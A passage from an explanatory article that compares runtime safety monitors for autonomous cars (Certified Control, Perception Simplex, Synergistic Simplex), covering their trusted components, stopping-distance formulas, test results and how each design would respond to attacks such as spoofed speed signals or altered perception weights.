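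The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system's part of the task. That ratio of almost 70 to 1 needs some care, because 2,064 of the 2,162 lines are in general-purpose libraries. But the main system in this test used no machine learning, so the ratio would be much higher in a real car. The team proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and used an automatic prover to check the argument about gaps for rows of up to about 100 points.

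A separate prototype checked lane markings. The main system submitted a camera image with the lane lines it had found. The monitor checked that the lines were parallel and the right distance apart, and that they matched bright or sharp edges in the image. On recorded drives from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several mistakes, but it also rejected some correct lines when the paint was faded or other cars hid the markings. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge is too slow for a real car.

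They also attacked this prototype with four malicious versions of the main system, which submitted false lane lines, altered images or timestamps, old images, or nothing at all. The monitor responded correctly to all four. It stopped the car if no certificate arrived for 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 24 metres.

### What Certified Control still has to trust

A 32-line monitor does not mean a 32-line TCB. For the claim "the car continues only if the road is clear", the TCB also includes:

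- the lidar, with its signing key and clock. The lidar prototype did not sign its points, but in a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 points with a shared secret took 1.4 milliseconds.
- whatever runs the monitor and isolates it. The monitor was written in Python, and the lane prototype used Docker containers, which share one Linux kernel. A verified kernel would be a much smaller base.
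- the limits that the monitor applies, such as the largest gap. If the main system could choose them, it could make almost any certificate pass.
- the location of the lane, unless another certificate proves it.
- the low-level controller, the brakes and the connection to them.

In a real car, the monitor would also need an authentic speed signal, just as PercepGuard does. The prototype always assumed the model car's top speed because its speed measurements were not accurate enough, but a real monitor would calculate the stopping distance from the current speed. At 30 metres per second and a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a car needs 60 metres to stop. If an intruder on the CAN bus falsified the speed as 15 metres per second, the monitor would accept evidence of only 15 clear metres.

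An open road may also provide too little evidence. In an empty lane, a lidar beam returns a point only if it hits the road. Bansal and colleagues report that the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset is mounted 2.18 metres high and has a range of 75 metres. A beam from that lidar that reaches a flat road within range can be at most 44 centimetres above it at a distance of 60 metres. At that speed, the monitor would have to either stop the car on an empty road or ignore everything higher up, such as the raised body of a truck trailer. This problem follows from the geometry, and Jackson and colleagues do not discuss it. A lidar with a longer range would reduce it.

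### Perception Simplex: a detector with known limits

Perception Simplex gives the monitor its own perception, an approach that Jackson and colleagues doubted. Bansal and colleagues keep this perception simple by having it detect only whether an obstacle is there. It doesn't need to distinguish a person from a car, because the vehicle should avoid hitting either.

The detector uses geometry instead of machine learning. It follows each column of lidar points upwards from the road, and where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees, it treats the points above as an obstacle. This is simple enough to calculate which obstacles it must detect. The result is a minimum height that grows with distance:

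y ≥ kx + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. Given the smallest obstacle that the car has to avoid, the formula provides a guaranteed detection distance. After subtracting a safety margin, the designers have a distance D in which the car must stop. The highest safe speed is then

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The smallest obstacle in the simulation was the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, and the simulated car's safe speed was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. That speed corresponds to a D of about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100 metres. To guarantee a stop from 30 metres per second, D would have to be about 60 metres.

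The 17.71 figure is also based on a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the slowest measured times for the detector and the override add up to 48 milliseconds. Using that delay lowers the result only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second. Bad weather has a much larger effect, as Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. By the same formula, the safe speed would fall to about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

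The team tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, with 7,565 recorded instances of obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none. In 153 cases, the dataset's bounding box was larger than the real object or in the wrong place, and in the other ten, the detector had split one vehicle into two. The result is strong, but the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames, so the instances are not independent tests.

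In simulation, the researchers removed obstacles from the main system's output. Below the safe speed, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the start. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and excludes attacks that deceive the lidar.

### Fewer needless stops, but more to trust

A monitor that brakes too often would make a car unusable. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested Perception Simplex with an obstacle in the next lane that the main system had missed. The car stopped unnecessarily in nine of ten runs. The 2022 paper found little effect on speed in a similar test, but its main system soon detected the obstacle, after which the monitor did not need to intervene.

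The new design, Synergistic Simplex, lets the monitor use the main system's lane markings. The monitor brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane. This raised the number of completed runs from one to seven out of ten. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the old and new designs both stopped in time in every run, while the main system alone always crashed.

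The drawback is that the monitor now relies on part of the software it is supposed to check. The paper's safety proof allows this because it assumes lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, so a fault in one does not cause a fault in the other. The paper also calculates what happens if both fail. Here f₁ is the chance that a lane fault alone leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the chance that an unnoticed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault also misleads the monitor. The values in the last column are illustrative.

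| Design | Chance of unsafe driving if both detectors fail | With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.8, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 82% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 46% |

Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal and outside the guarantee. That may be reasonable for random faults, which rarely affect both detectors at once, but an attacker who controls the main system can falsify both outputs together. In the tests, a single neural network produced both outputs, so altered weights might affect both.

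### Which attacks would a monitor stop?

Perception Simplex has another weakness against an intruder. Its monitor brakes only if the main system has failed to report an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues explain that if the main system reports a deer, the monitor withdraws even if the car then hits it, because swerving into traffic might be worse. An intruder could exploit this by reporting a pedestrian correctly and then driving on. The design tolerates perception mistakes but still depends on the planning software to respond properly.

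Certified Control does not have this gap, because the monitor has to approve the action itself. The table shows how each of the two designs would respond to an attack. These responses are inferred from the designs and assume that every brake and accelerator command must pass through the monitor.

| Attack | Certified Control | Perception Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| A patch or altered weights hide a stopped car from the main system | Stops the car | Brakes, with a guarantee below the safe speed |
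| An intruder reports the obstacle but drives on | Stops the car | Does not intervene |
| A false "person" label makes the main system brake | Allows it | Allows it |
| A hardware Trojan in the lidar hides an obstacle | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |
| A mirror creates a large lidar phantom | Stops needlessly | Brakes needlessly |

Both monitors can remove the camera, the detection network and its weights from the TCB for the policy "the car doesn't hit a stationary obstacle". The lidar then becomes more important, because nothing checks it. A second sensor could help, but the designers would have to decide what the monitor does when the sensors disagree.

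Neither design ensures that the car brakes only when it should. With Certified Control, an intruder in the main system can stop the car at any time by withholding certificates. This is dangerous on a motorway, but it gives the intruder much less power than free control of the brakes and accelerator would. The stop itself must also be safe, and Jackson and colleagues admit that their approach becomes more problematic when interventions carry their own risks.

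### Could PercepGuard be the monitor?

PercepGuard would be a poor replacement for either monitor. It checks whether an object's label fits its movement, so it can't respond to an object that the detector has missed. It also relies on the main system for its boxes and tracks. A certificate could include signed camera images to support those boxes, but the monitor would then need a simple way to check that a box contains a vehicle. The lane prototype could check for edges and parallel lines, but no equally simple test exists for every kind of vehicle or pedestrian. PercepGuard is also a neural network, and specifying how a person moves is almost as hard as specifying how a person looks.

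PercepGuard could instead work alongside a lidar monitor that does not use labels. A false label cannot affect this monitor, but it can still make the main system brake hard for a car mislabelled as a person. The monitor would not prevent that braking, whereas PercepGuard was designed to detect the false label. If an intruder switched PercepGuard off, the car would lose its protection against some needless braking, but the monitor could still stop it from driving into a stationary obstacle.

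SAVIOR, the defence that compares sensor readings with the laws of motion, would fit more easily inside a monitor. Its predictions come from equations that engineers can examine. It could also check the speed the monitor uses to calculate stopping distance. It would need at least one motion sensor that the intruder does not control.
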